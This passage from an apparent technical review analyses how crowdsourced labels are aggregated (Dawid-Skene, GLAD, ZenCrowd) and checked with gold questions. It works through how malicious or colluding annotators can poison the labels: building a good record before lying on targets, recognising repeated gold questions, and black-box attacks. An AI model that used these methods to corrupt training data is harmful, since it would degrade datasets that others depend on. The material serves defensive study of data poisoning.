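| Pedestrian | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cyclist | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| Wheelchair user | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The requester could fill in such a table directly only by knowing the true classes, which the model is meant to estimate. Dawid and Skene avoided this problem with expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from a rough guess at the classes, usually each answer's share of the votes, and then alternates between two steps.

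One step estimates the labels. Let πᵤ(j, l) be the probability that annotator u answers l when the truth is j, and let pⱼ be the share of items in class j. The probability that item i belongs to class j is then

Tᵢⱼ ∝ pⱼ × Πᵤ πᵤ(j, xᵢᵤ),

where xᵢᵤ is u's answer and the product runs over everyone who labeled the item. The sign ∝ means that the program scales the results to add up to 1 across the classes.

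The other step uses these probabilities to estimate the annotators:

πᵤ(j, l) = (sum of Tᵢⱼ over the items that u labeled l) / (sum of Tᵢⱼ over all items that u labeled).

The new pⱼ is the average of Tᵢⱼ over all items. The two steps repeat until the estimates converge, and each item then gets its most probable class.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if annotators err independently of each other. If they do, three annotators whose answers carry some information are enough to estimate the two-class model without any known true labels, according to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026).

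Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each label the same 2,000 pictures, half of them stop signs and half speed-limit signs. All three agree on 1,417 pictures. Ada disagrees with the other two on 73, Ben on 255 and Cleo on 255. If the disagreements are spread evenly over both kinds of sign, a single accuracy figure describes each annotator. At the start, a label with two of the three votes has a probability of 2/3, so the first estimate of Ada's accuracy is

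(1,417 + 73 × 1/3 + 510 × 2/3) / 2,000 = 89.1%.

| Round | Ada's accuracy | Ben's and Cleo's accuracy | Chance that Ben and Cleo are right when Ada disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 67% |
| 1 | 89.1% | 86.0% | 82% |
| 2 | 94.0% | 86.4% | 72% |
| 3 | 95.7% | 86.1% | 63% |
| 6 | 97.2% | 85.5% | 49% |
| Settled | 98.0% | 85.0% | 40% |

Ada's estimated accuracy rises because she seldom disagrees with both other annotators, while Ben and Cleo often do. By the sixth round, her answer outweighs theirs combined, so the final label is always hers from then on. The counts in this example are what annotators with accuracies of 98%, 85% and 85% would produce on average, so the model has recovered the true accuracies from the disagreements alone. Its labels are wrong 2.0% of the time, compared with 2.8% for majority voting.

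### One number per annotator, and difficult items

Simpler models replace the confusion matrix with one number. ZenCrowd, for example, gives each annotator a single probability p of answering correctly, whatever the true class. With two equally common classes, each vote then multiplies the odds of its answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the method is a weighted vote in which each annotator has the weight

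ln(p / (1 − p)).

These weights can grow quickly as the steps repeat. Zheng and colleagues work through an example using PM, a method closely related to CRH, the weighting method for numerical answers. Three workers judge whether pairs of product descriptions match. After the first round, the workers have made three, two and one apparent mistakes, which gives them weights of 0, 0.41 and 1.10. By the end, their weights are practically zero, 0.29 and 16.09. The third worker happened to be right about every pair, but a worker with that weight would also have decided every label if they had been lying about one.

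Other models allow for difficult items. In GLAD, the probability that an annotator of ability q answers an item of easiness d correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−d × q)).

An annotator with ability q = 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with d = 2, but only 62% of the time on a harder item with d = 0.25. The annotator's vote has weight d × q. Difficulty therefore scales every vote on an item by the same factor, which doesn't change the winning label if the two classes are equally common. Difficulty can still affect the outcome indirectly, because a mistake on a hard item lowers an annotator's estimated ability less than a mistake on an easy one.

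*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan et al., 2026) uses a different formula, taken from the theory of school tests. In its simplest version, an annotator's chance of labeling an item correctly depends on ability minus difficulty, so even a competent annotator can fall below 50% on a very hard item, which GLAD does not allow. This suits images that mislead most people.

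Zheng and colleagues compared 17 methods on crowds in which nobody had planted attackers. The table gives the accuracy of four of them.

| Data (answers per item) | Majority vote | ZenCrowd | GLAD | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching products (3) | 89.7% | 92.8% | 92.2% | 93.7% |
| Opinions in tweets (20) | 93.3% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Relevance of documents (4.9) | 54.2% | 48.2% | 53.6% | 61.3% |
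| Adult content on websites (8.4) | 36.0% | 35.3% | 36.5% | 36.1% |

Dawid-Skene performed best on three of the four. Zheng and colleagues attribute its lead on the products to workers being much better at one class than at the other, which a single number cannot represent. One visible difference proves that two products don't match, but a worker has to check everything to be sure that they do. Modelling difficulty brought little benefit and took far longer. On the documents, GLAD ran for more than an hour and a half, compared with 11 seconds for Dawid-Skene.

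Wullschleger and colleagues got somewhat better results by modeling item difficulty. Their models scored best on four of six datasets, though by small margins. One of the six has photographs of easily confused animals, labeled by 20 laypeople who were right about 66% of the time on average. On these photographs, the methods that recorded which species each person confused did clearly better than the others.

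### How the model catches a constant liar

The weight formula shows what happens to someone who gives a wrong answer almost every time:

| Estimated accuracy | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|
| 98% | 3.89 |
| 95% | 2.94 |
| 85% | 1.73 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 5% | −2.94 |

A spammer's estimated accuracy ends up near 50%, so their votes have almost no influence. An annotator who always lies gets a negative weight, so each of their votes counts as evidence for the other label. Suppose one honest annotator correctly answers "stop sign", while another honest annotator mistakenly answers "speed-limit sign" and the liar gives the same wrong answer. A majority vote would choose the wrong label. If both honest annotators have an accuracy of 85%, their votes cancel out, and the liar's reversed vote makes the final label "stop sign".

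Recent simulations confirm Dawid-Skene's advantage over majority voting. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid-Skene was more accurate than majority voting by six to seven percentage points when the simulated crowd included adversarial annotators, and by 3.0 to 3.5 points when it did not. A simpler weighted vote barely improved on majority voting, and with three votes per item the two gave identical results. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which is about scoring AI systems from people's judgments, simulated crowds in which up to 40% of annotators were adversarial. Dawid-Skene had the lowest error throughout, while majority voting deteriorated sharply.

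This protection fails when close to half the workers are malicious. For *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) took the real product and tweet datasets that Zheng and colleagues had used and added workers who always gave the wrong answer. Dawid-Skene withstood small numbers of these workers well, but its accuracy fell to zero once they made up between 40% and 50% of the total. Wullschleger and colleagues point out a symmetry that would explain the drop to zero. A model of this kind fits the answers equally well if you switch the inferred label on every item to the other of the two labels and treat good annotators as bad and bad ones as good. The requester resolves the ambiguity by starting from the majority vote, which amounts to assuming that most annotators are honest, so if most are lying, the honest ones get the negative weights.

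### How a good record buys extra votes

In the earlier example, Ada's 98% accuracy gave her a weight of 3.89, while Ben and Cleo, at 85% each, had a combined weight of 3.47. Ada could mislabel 40 of 2,000 signs and still be 98% accurate. If she chose those 40 signs and lied about them, while Ben and Cleo erred on them as often as they do elsewhere, the pattern of agreement would not change. Dawid-Skene would accept all 40 lies because Ada's weight exceeds the other two combined, whereas majority voting would reject about 29 of them because Ben and Cleo would both give the right answer.

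Disguise is therefore more dangerous here than under majority voting, where a malicious annotator's correct answers only help the requester.

The next table extends the earlier majority-voting calculation to a larger crowd. The assumptions are that 10% of the pool is malicious, that each malicious annotator has an estimated accuracy of 98% and lies about every target item, and that honest annotators label those items correctly. The columns on the right differ in the honest annotators' estimated accuracy over the whole dataset.

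| Votes per item | Liars needed: majority vote | Liars needed: honest rated 95% | Liars needed: honest rated 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 (wins 2.8% of targets) | 2 (2.8%) | 1 (27.1%) |
| 5 | 3 (0.9%) | 3 (0.9%) | 2 (8.1%) |
| 7 | 4 (0.3%) | 4 (0.3%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| 11 | 6 (0.03%) | 5 (0.3%) | 4 (1.9%) |

Weighting votes does the requester almost no harm if honest annotators are nearly as accurate as the attacker appears to be. If they are much less accurate, it does great harm, and with three votes per item it raises the attacker's success rate almost tenfold. Requesters with mediocre crowds can benefit most from a worker-quality model, but they also face the greatest risk from using one.

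This result comes from a formula for two classes. With ten classes and errors spread evenly among them, two honest annotators who independently pick the same class are much stronger evidence, and a lone liar would need an estimated accuracy of 99.7% to outweigh them. Even with two classes, a lone liar wins only narrowly. When Ada contradicts both Ben and Cleo, the model gives her answer a probability of only 60%, so a requester who sent doubtful labels to a reviewer would send this one. But if two liars with estimated accuracies of 98% outvote one honest annotator at 85%, the false label has a probability of 99.8%.

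These probabilities are useful only if they are accurate, and temperature scaling, a common correction, does not always make them so. It makes all of a method's probabilities more or less extreme by the same factor. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) found that it failed to correct the probabilities from weighted majority votes.

A full confusion matrix protects against one kind of targeted attack that defeats a single accuracy figure. In the earlier dataset of 20,000 images, 400 show a wheelchair user. An annotator who always answers no when asked whether an image shows one is right 98% of the time, so a single-number model gives this annotator a weight of 3.89. In Dawid-Skene, the matrix row for wheelchair users shows that the annotator also answers no for those images. Because the answer is the same whatever the truth, it carries no weight, like the answer of a spammer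 in Raykar and Yu's sense.

Two honest annotators can then decide the label. If each finds 85% of wheelchair users and wrongly reports a wheelchair user in 1% of the other images, each yes adds ln(0.85/0.01) = 4.4 to the log-odds that one is present. Two yeses add 8.9, which outweighs the 3.9 subtracted because wheelchair users are rare.

The matrix has no row for a subgroup, however, so an annotator who mislabels only one subgroup can still score well on the whole class, and each false label carries more weight the smaller the subgroup is. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 stop signs have stickers, and an annotator calls those speed-limit signs but labels the other 95% correctly. If this annotator also gets 99% of real speed-limit signs right, each false label has a weight of ln(0.99/0.05) = 3.0, which is less than the combined 3.47 of two honest annotators at 85%. If only 200 signs had stickers,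 the weight would be ln(0.99/0.02) = 3.9, which is more than that of the two honest annotators.

### An attacker who sees every answer

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) looked for the most damage that a few malicious workers could do to Dawid-Skene. Their attacker wants to change as many final labels as possible, no matter which ones. As a worst case, they assume the attacker knows the aggregation method and all the honest answers, perhaps by eavesdropping on the traffic between workers and the platform.

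Their program chooses the malicious answers to maximise the number of final labels that change, plus a bonus for the accuracy that Dawid-Skene assigns to the malicious workers. It alternates between running Dawid-Skene on all the answers and adjusting the malicious ones. Much as in the attack on CRH by Fang and colleagues, the malicious workers raise their estimated reliability on items where the honest workers agree firmly, and use it to overturn labels where the honest answers are closely split.

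Miao and colleagues tested the attack on three real sets of answers and averaged the results over 50 runs. Each malicious worker labeled as many items as the average honest worker, and the items were chosen at random.

| Data | Items | Honest workers | Honest labels per item | Final labels changed with 27% malicious workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this smile one of enjoyment? | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 | Nearly 50% |
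| Do these products match? | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | Fewer than for the smiles |
| Is this tweet positive? | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | About 2% at most |

On the smile pictures, workers who answered at random or always contradicted the estimated truth achieved very little by comparison. In another test with only two malicious workers, more than 10% of the final labels changed when each worker labeled 250 smile pictures. That is at least 214 changed labels from 500 malicious answers. Some of the changes may have been to pictures that neither worker labeled, because malicious answers also alter the estimated accuracy of honest workers.

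The tweets were little affected, most likely because each had twenty labels, even though the honest workers did not agree especially well about them. On a scale of disagreement from 0 to 1, Zheng and colleagues measured 0.85 for the tweets and 0.38 for the products. The smiles had more labels per item than the products but were affected more, perhaps because it is hard to tell from a photograph whether a smile is genuine.

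Tahmasebian and colleagues object that Miao and colleagues count every changed label as a success, including labels that the attack corrected. Suppose a quarter of the labels are wrong, and an attack flips half of all labels regardless of which are right. The attack turns 37.5% of the labels from right to wrong but corrects another 12.5%, so accuracy falls by 25 points, half the change rate. The figure of nearly 50% for the smiles is therefore an upper limit on the harm.

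Tahmasebian and colleagues ran a similar attack against eight aggregation methods and measured accuracy against the true answers. Accuracy still fell quickly for every method, and it reached zero with fewer malicious workers than when the workers always lied. The objection therefore reduces the size of Miao and colleagues' result, but a fully informed attacker is still much more dangerous than one who always lies.

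### Targets chosen without inside knowledge

Tahmasebian and colleagues doubt that attacks requiring access to everyone else's answers are a realistic threat, because a crowd worker is unlikely to see those answers. They also tested attackers who know only the items assigned to them. In the targeted version, malicious workers gave wrong answers on a chosen 20% of the products or 10% of the tweets and answered everything else correctly.

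Dawid-Skene was among the most robust methods when workers lied about everything, but among the weakest when they lied only about target items. Its accuracy on those items fell further than that of most other methods. Its overall accuracy stayed high, and generally rose as more malicious workers joined, because most of those workers' answers were correct.

This happens because Dawid-Skene, like Raykar and Yu's model, assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on every item of a class. It therefore applies the accuracy that malicious workers earn on ordinary items to the targets too. When Tahmasebian and colleagues made the target group large enough, Dawid-Skene recovered, because the malicious workers had then given too many false labels to keep a high estimated accuracy. This matches the calculation for stickered stop signs.

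Two other methods, LAA-S and MV-Soft, did better against targeted lies. LAA-S is a neural network that infers labels from the pattern of answers without explicitly estimating each worker's accuracy. MV-Soft rates workers only on items about which people disagree, so a malicious worker earns no credit for easy items on which everyone agrees and loses the simplest way to appear reliable.

An attacker without particular targets benefits from disguise only up to a point. Tahmasebian and colleagues had malicious workers answer honestly on a varying share of their items. A little honesty made the workers harder to identify and increased the damage to the more sophisticated methods. With more honesty, accuracy rose again because the workers were supplying mostly correct answers. The best level varied considerably between methods and datasets, so a real attacker would have trouble finding it. A targeted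 attacker doesn't have this problem, since honest answers on other items don't weaken the attack.

Knowing other people's answers may not help a targeted attacker much either. Tahmasebian and colleagues found that the simple targeted attack was more effective than the optimised one when there were few malicious workers. The optimised attack gives up some damage to avoid detection. The comparison is loose because the optimised attack had far fewer targets (1% of the products and 0.5% of the tweets).

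### An attacker who has to guess the method

In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) relaxed the full-knowledge assumption by studying an attacker who does not know which aggregation method the requester uses. They also let this attacker choose which items to label. They show that majority voting, ZenCrowd and Dawid-Skene can all be written as weighted votes. Their program, SubPac, plans an attack on one of these methods, and the attacker hopes it will also work on the method the requester uses. SubPac favours items on which honest workers disagree.

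They count a success only when a correct final label becomes wrong, which answers Tahmasebian and colleagues' objection. The table shows the results when five malicious workers each labeled half of the items. The shares of answers follow from the dataset sizes.

| Data (honest answers per item) | Malicious share of workers | Malicious share of answers | Planned for and used on Dawid-Skene | Planned for Dawid-Skene, used on majority vote | Planned for majority vote, used on Dawid-Skene |
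|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text (10) | 6.2% | 20% | 26.7% | 22.0% | 0% |
| Does one sentence imply another? (10) | 3.0% | 20% | 31.0% | 19.4% | 0.4% |
| Tweets (20) | 5.6% | 11% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Products (3) | 2.8% | 45% | 93.5% | 47.3% | 5.8% |

An attack planned for Dawid-Skene also worked on majority voting, but one planned for majority voting had little effect on Dawid-Skene. This fits the earlier argument that Dawid-Skene gives little weight to workers who attack without disguise. Majority voting does not track workers' reliability, so disguise is unnecessary there but does not weaken the attack. Keeping the aggregation method secret therefore does little to protect the requester from an attacker who assumes it is Dawid-Skene.

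The attackers' small share of the workforce understates the scale of the attack, because in the product data 2.8% of the workers supplied 45% of the answers. Five attackers who choose the same product pair can outvote its three honest workers without a sophisticated strategy. If they can do this for half of the pairs, a 47% success rate against majority voting is close to the most they can achieve. A cap on how many items one account may label would have prevented most of this, at least until the attacker obtained more accounts.

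SubPac still relies on seeing all the honest answers. Chen and colleagues also tried a weaker attacker who could see them for only 30% of the items and labeled only those. They planned the attack for Dawid-Skene and used it on weighted majority voting. Here are the results beside those for an attacker with full sight of the answers:

| Data | Success, all answers visible | Success, 30% visible |
|---|---|---|
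| Order of events | 26.8% | 1.84% |
| Sentence implication | 27.8% | 1.39% |
| Tweets | 11.9% | 0.16% |
| Products | 48.4% | 0.30% |

The weaker attacker labeled 30% of the items instead of half, and had one worker instead of five on the products, so lack of knowledge is not the only reason for the drop. Chen and colleagues emphasise that SubPac still did several times better than Miao and colleagues' method. But fewer than 2% of the labels changed, which matters more to a requester.

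Assuming full knowledge is thus a poor way to estimate how much general damage a crowd worker could do. An attacker who wants to spoil as many labels as possible has to find the items on which honest workers disagree, and wastes most of the effort without seeing their answers. The assumption matters much less for an attacker who wants one kind of object mislabeled, because that attacker can recognise the targets in the picture and build a good record by labeling everything else correctly.

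All of these attacks used binary questions, and all but the smile questions were about text. As with box edges, annotators should disagree less about a stop sign in daylight, so an attacker would have fewer close votes to overturn. The level of disagreement about a distant or half-hidden object is probably closer to that for the smiles.

### When some of the annotators are models

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly combined human answers with those of language models and other classifiers. The simplest way is to count the model as another annotator. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) labeled job advertisements by a majority vote of two people and one language model. *CrowdAgent* (2025) combines labels from large language models, smaller models and people. It uses a probabilistic aggregation method to estimate how certain each label is, and people label the least certain items.

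Using a model as one of the voters reduces the number of votes that can be bribed, but the model's errors can be predictable. Suppose 10% of human annotators are malicious, honest annotators make no mistakes, and each item's label is decided by a majority vote of two humans and one model. If the model labels the targeted items correctly, the attacker needs both human votes and succeeds on 1% of the targets, compared with 2.8% when all three voters are human. If the model already makes the mistake the attacker wants, one malicious vote is enough, and the attacker succeeds on 19%.

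A worker-quality model can make this worse. If the machine labels 98% of all items correctly and the two people each label 85% correctly, the machine's vote outweighs both of theirs combined, just as Ada's did. Its mistakes on a rare class would then enter the dataset even without an attacker, unless the method keeps a full confusion matrix and has enough examples of that class to estimate its row.

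*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) describes CROWDLAB, which combines annotators' votes with a classifier's predictions and needs no known answers. Unlike the methods above, the classifier takes the item itself as input, so its predictions can contradict a group of dishonest annotators. But if it was trained on labels from the same crowd, and the crowd consistently mislabeled one group, its predictions may support the false label. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

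Using several models creates a different problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, show that this can badly distort the results of Dawid-Skene and other methods that assume independent errors. In one example with three annotators, such a method chooses the wrong label with near certainty even though it uses the correct accuracy for each annotator. They propose a model that also estimates how strongly each pair of annotators tends to agree, and it outperformed the standard methods on three real tasks with six language models as judges. The same flaw helps human colluders, because Dawid-Skene adds up their weights as though they had judged the picture separately.

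When there are only two annotators, Dawid-Skene cannot identify the more reliable one from their answers alone. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models, so it used 400 human labels to set the starting confusion matrices. Whoever supplies such starting labels influences the result far more than the number of labels would suggest.

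Annotators tend to accept a machine's label, which also makes their votes less independent. To counter this, the method in *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a paper on historical documents, shows human reviewers two conflicting machine answers, so they must choose between the two.

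## Gold-standard checks

Gold questions compare each annotator's answers with known answers rather than with other annotators' answers, so a group cannot pass by agreeing on a wrong answer. But each annotator answers only a few gold questions, and these may not include anything a malicious annotator wants to mislabel.

### Quizzes, hidden questions and feedback

An entry quiz is a set of gold questions that annotators must answer before they get paid work. Hidden gold questions come later, mixed in with ordinary items that look the same. Visible gold questions are mixed in too, but annotators see the correct answer and a score as soon as they submit their own answer.

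*Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes the default settings on Figure Eight, the marketplace formerly called CrowdFlower. A newcomer took a quiz of ten gold questions and then received pages of ten items, nine ordinary and one gold. To count as trusted, an annotator had to answer at least four gold questions and get 70% right. In the paper's setting, annotators never saw the same gold question twice and did at most nine pages, so each saw at most 19 gold questions.

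Some requesters are stricter. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), a study of how image generators handle words with two meanings, required annotators to score 85% on an entry exam before labeling its images. After that, each task had a 10% chance of being a gold task, and the project blocked annotators for wrong answers to these. It drew the gold tasks from about 2,000 images, roughly 2% of the dataset. It also limited annotators to 200 tasks a day and suspended anyone who labeled an image in under a second.

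An entry quiz keeps out people who cannot do the task, but a malicious annotator can pass it by labeling correctly until it ends. The quiz does make each duplicate account slightly more work to set up, because each one has to pass.

Some checks need no known answer, such as showing an annotator the same image twice. *ImageNet-D* (2024), which introduced a set of synthetic pictures for testing image classifiers, combined this check with known-answer ones. It showed annotators up to 20 images at a time, of which one clearly belonged to the category in question, one clearly did not, and two appeared twice. It discarded all the answers of anyone who failed a check, including by labeling a repeated image inconsistently. Repeated images expose guessing but not consistent mislabeling, since someone who labels every wheelchair user "cyclist" gives the same answer both times.

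### Scoring boxes against gold

To score an annotator's boxes, software first matches them to the gold boxes. The widely used labeling program CVAT pairs boxes whose IoU reaches a threshold and then compares their classes, according to *Automated QA, Review & Honeypots*, part of its manual. It counts unmatched gold boxes as missed and unmatched annotator boxes as extra. The requester can set a pass mark for a metric such as recall, the share of gold boxes that the annotator found and labeled correctly.

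An error of a few pixels matters more on a small box, so the threshold can vary with the object's size. In the manual's example, the threshold is 0.4 for an object of 100 square pixels, 0.9 for one of 1,000, and 0.65 halfway between.

Adding more gold images doesn't catch boxes with small errors, because any box above the IoU threshold counts as correct. At a threshold of 0.8, the earlier 85-pixel pedestrian box with 15% cut off its height always passes, because its IoU is 0.85. CVAT can also score how much of the two outlines lies within a set number of pixels of each other. If the pedestrian's box is 34 pixels wide and the tolerance is 3 pixels, the shortened box scores about 0.82, so it fails only if the pass mark is higher than that.

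Whether an annotator passes also depends on how the program combines scores across classes. In an example from CVAT, the gold images contain 90 cars and 10 pedestrians, and an annotator marks every car but only five of the pedestrians. Overall recall is 95%, which is above the pass mark of 80%. The annotator would fail if the program used the average of the two classes' recalls (75%) or the lower of the two (50%). CVAT uses the overall figure by default.

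### What nineteen questions can detect

Suppose an annotator labels every wheelchair user "cyclist" and everything else correctly. Wheelchair users make up 2% of the items and, on average, 2% of the gold questions. The chance that none of 19 gold questions shows a wheelchair user is 0.98¹⁹ ≈ 68%, so the annotator has a 32% chance of answering at least one incorrectly.

One miss does not fail the annotator, though. With 14 right answers out of 19 the score is 74%, and with 13 it is 68%, so it takes six misses to fall below a 70% pass mark. The chance of at least six is

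Σ C(19, j) × 0.02ʲ × 0.98¹⁹⁻ʲ, for j from 6 to 19,

which is about one in a million. The same formula gives the chances for other annotators:

| Annotator | Misses at least one of 19 | Scores below 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin on yes-or-no questions | over 99.9% | 97% |
| Honest, wrong 20% of the time | 99% | 16% |
| Honest, wrong 5% of the time | 62% | 0.02% |
| Lies about a class that makes up 2% of items | 32% | 0.0001% |

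Gold questions work very well against spammers, but an annotator who falsifies only targeted labels scores better on them than a careful honest annotator. Allowing fewer mistakes doesn't solve this. An annotator who does 200 tasks a day with 10% gold sees about 20 gold questions daily. A rule that blocked annotators after one miss would catch the targeted liar on the first day 33% of the time, but it would also block 64% of honest annotators with a 5% error rate. Such a rule is fair only if the gold questions are so clear that honest annotators almost never miss them.

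Choosing the gold questions by class works much better. If the requester adds ten questions that show wheelchair users, the liar gets at most 19 of 29 right (66%) and always fails. An annotator who lies about only half of the wheelchair users still passes the combined test about 98% of the time. But if the ten questions have their own 70% pass mark, this annotator fails 83% of the time. About 5% of honest annotators who recognise 85% of wheelchair users would also fail the separate mark.

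Without this selection, an annotator would have to answer 500 gold questions to see ten with wheelchair users. But the requester has to guess the attacker's target. Covering 20 classes with ten gold questions each takes 200 questions per annotator, which adds a fifth to the work of someone who labels 1,000 items. Even then, the gold stop signs may not include any with stickers. CVAT lets a requester set a separate pass mark for objects with a particular attribute, but only if someone has thought to record that attribute.

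Chen and colleagues tested whether gold questions would expose workers who follow SubPac, their attack on aggregation methods. They gave each worker ten randomly chosen gold questions and compared two malicious workers with the honest ones.

| Data | Malicious workers' score | Honest workers' score |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 74.1% | 83.5% |
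| Tweets | 86.9% | 79.5% |
| Products | 90.5% | 78.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that their malicious workers appear even more able than honest ones on average. Across the four datasets together, the malicious workers scored slightly higher (81.7% against 81.4%), but they did clearly worse in two of the four. Even in those two, ten questions are too few to identify them reliably. With a 70% pass mark, someone who is right 75.4% of the time passes a test of that length about 79% of the time, compared with 94% for someone who is right 84% of the time. Workers who flipped every label, answered at random or followed the earlier method of Miao and colleagues scored far below the honest workers.

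### Why a small gold set becomes recognisable

All of these figures assume that annotators cannot tell which questions are gold. Checco and colleagues, who first published the idea in *All That Glitters Is Gold* (2018), show why that assumption can fail. Gold questions should look like ordinary items, have one clear answer and rarely repeat. But experts have to write them and requesters have to pay annotators to answer them, so requesters keep the set small and end up repeating questions.

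A single annotator may never see the same gold question twice, but annotators who compare what they have seen will notice that most items come up a few times and some come up far more often. In Checco and colleagues' example, a job has 2,000 ordinary items with three answers each, and 100 gold questions. The table shows how often each item appears under the default settings and how often it would appear with 320 gold questions.

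| Pages per worker | Workers needed | Appearances of an ordinary item | Appearances of a gold question (100 in the set) | Appearances of a gold question (320 in the set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 667 | 3 | 73 | 23 |
| 3 | 222 | 3 | 29 | 9 |
| 9 | 74 | 3 | 14 | 4 |

Checco and colleagues modelled how soon a group of workers would recognise gold questions, counting a question as recognised once it had appeared more often than an ordinary question ever would. They report that when 5% of the questions were gold, the chance of recognising a gold question passed 99.9% after 50 workers had taken part. When more than 16% were gold and each worker answered about 30 questions, the chance was still below 20% after a quarter of the work was done.

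A direct calculation from the same settings reproduces the result for 16% but not for 5%. After 50 workers had done one page each, a gold question would have appeared five or six times on average, and the chance of more than three appearances would be about 81%. That chance would reach 99.9% after about 115 workers, which is still early in the job because they would have given only about a sixth of the answers.

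A targeted attacker needs to recognise even fewer gold questions. If the requester draws the 100 gold questions at random, only about two of them show wheelchair users. A group that knew those two pictures could label them correctly and mislabel every other picture of a wheelchair user. The ten extra gold questions in the earlier calculation have the same weakness if every annotator gets the same ten.

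### A replay and a live experiment

Checco and colleagues tested the idea on real work by replaying the logs of a finished job in which 336 workers had sorted sentences from political texts by policy area. The job had unusually many gold questions, 12.4% of the total, and ten answers to each ordinary question, so the researchers also thinned the logs to more typical levels. In their simulation, all the workers shared what they saw. Once the group had enough information, its members answered only the questions that were probably gold, and they guessed on any gold question they failed to recognise.

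Average accuracy stayed above the 70% pass mark at every setting. When either the share of gold or the number of answers per question was low, working time fell to a fifth of the original once the group had collected enough sightings. Workers then answered about two of the ten questions on each page and ignored the rest. In a second log, with 230 workers and 4.3% gold, workers saved less time, about half, and accuracy fell by 4% but stayed above the pass mark.

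These results depend heavily on all workers colluding. Checco and colleagues reason that if only a fraction of workers collude, by the end of the job they know as much as a fully colluding crowd would have known after that fraction of the work. A group with 10% of the workers therefore finishes with only what the whole crowd knew after the first tenth of the job, when the time saved was negligible.

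The calculation is reassuring for a single job whose gold set is in proportion to its size, but less so when a requester reuses the same gold for a much larger dataset. If the job is ten times as long and the gold set stays the same, a group with 10% of the workers sees each gold question as often as the entire crowd did in the original job. CVAT's *Quality Control for Annotation* recommends hidden gold for large projects because the same images can serve many batches, but it also warns that annotators may begin to recognise the images if there are too few. In its example, each batch of 20 gets two images from a gold set of three, so anyone who labels two batches must see at least one gold image again.

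The workers in the replay wanted to save effort. Checco and colleagues sympathize with them, describing gold questions as a form of surveillance and hoping that the possibility of an attack will push platforms to rely more on trust. A saboteur would use knowledge of the gold questions to decide when it is safe to lie, but neither log contains anyone who did so. Time saved is therefore an imperfect measure of the danger. A malicious annotator could label every ordinary car and pedestrian carefully, and use the same knowledge to mislabel only the wheelchair users who are not in gold questions.

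Checco and colleagues also ran a live experiment to see how workers behave when they know which questions are gold. They asked 244 workers from 46 countries whether customers' reviews of shoes and clothes mentioned a problem with size or fit. One group saw a marker on every gold question, another saw unreliable markers, and a third saw none.

Workers whose markers reliably identified the gold questions spent more time on those questions but did not neglect the others. After the first three pages, which they seem to have used to test the markers, they got 92% of the ordinary questions right, compared with 64% in the group without markers. Workers with unreliable markers behaved like those with none. The researchers suggest that the work was less stressful when workers knew which questions were checks.

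This result is weak evidence about how colluders would behave. The requester had supplied the markers and told workers about them, so workers knew they were in an experiment and had no reason to falsify anything. The result does suggest that many ordinary workers would not abuse their knowledge of the markers, which limits how many would join a group that did.

### Making the gold harder to recognise

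Raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% slowed the group down in the replay, but Checco and colleagues estimate that it would add 54% to the cost of the crowd's work. They assume that crowd workers earn the minimum wage and that the experts who write gold questions cost more than four times as much.

Serving the least-seen gold question first requires no extra resources, but it did not help. When Checco and colleagues repeated the replay with this rule, accuracy changed by less than 2.5 percentage points and working time by a few seconds, and neither difference was statistically significant. They explain that with so few gold questions, random selection already spreads appearances about as evenly as this rule does.

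They expect collecting more answers per ordinary item to help little, because it requires more workers, each of whom also takes the quiz and answers hidden gold questions. In the example job, doubling the number of answers would double the appearances of both gold questions and ordinary items, leaving their ratio unchanged.

Keeping workers for longer is more promising. Most of the repetition comes from entry quizzes, since a worker who leaves after one page has answered 11 gold questions and only nine ordinary ones. If everyone stays for nine pages, each gold question appears 14 times rather than 73. Long-serving workers also tend to get better at the task. But with fewer workers, a single malicious annotator handles a larger share of the work.

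A requester could also generate a new gold question each time. Checco and colleagues call this the ideal solution, provided the questions differ enough, because colluding workers can match similar items. Their other suggestions have clearer drawbacks. Flagging workers who spend longer on gold questions would penalise some honest ones, and colluders could even out their timing. A platform could hide the technical details that make copies of an item easy to match, but workers would still recognise a striking photograph.

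Gold checks can also work without repeating images. In a second CVAT mode, experts label a random sample of the images that annotators are already labeling. Each sampled image appears only in its normal place, so annotators can't identify it by how often it appears. The expert work grows with the dataset. CVAT recommends a sample of 5% to 15%, which means at least 1,000 images for a dataset of 20,000, and a random 1,000 would include only about 20 wheelchair users.

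### Gold questions chosen by models

Expert time is the main expense of a large gold set, so researchers have tried using models to pick the questions. For clear examples of a category, the *ImageNet-D* team chose images that several classifiers had already labeled correctly. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studied a task in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. A model trained to predict these choices picks the pairs it is most certain about, and experts can then remove bad ones. On the most certain 10% of pairs, the model agreed with the human labels more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets.

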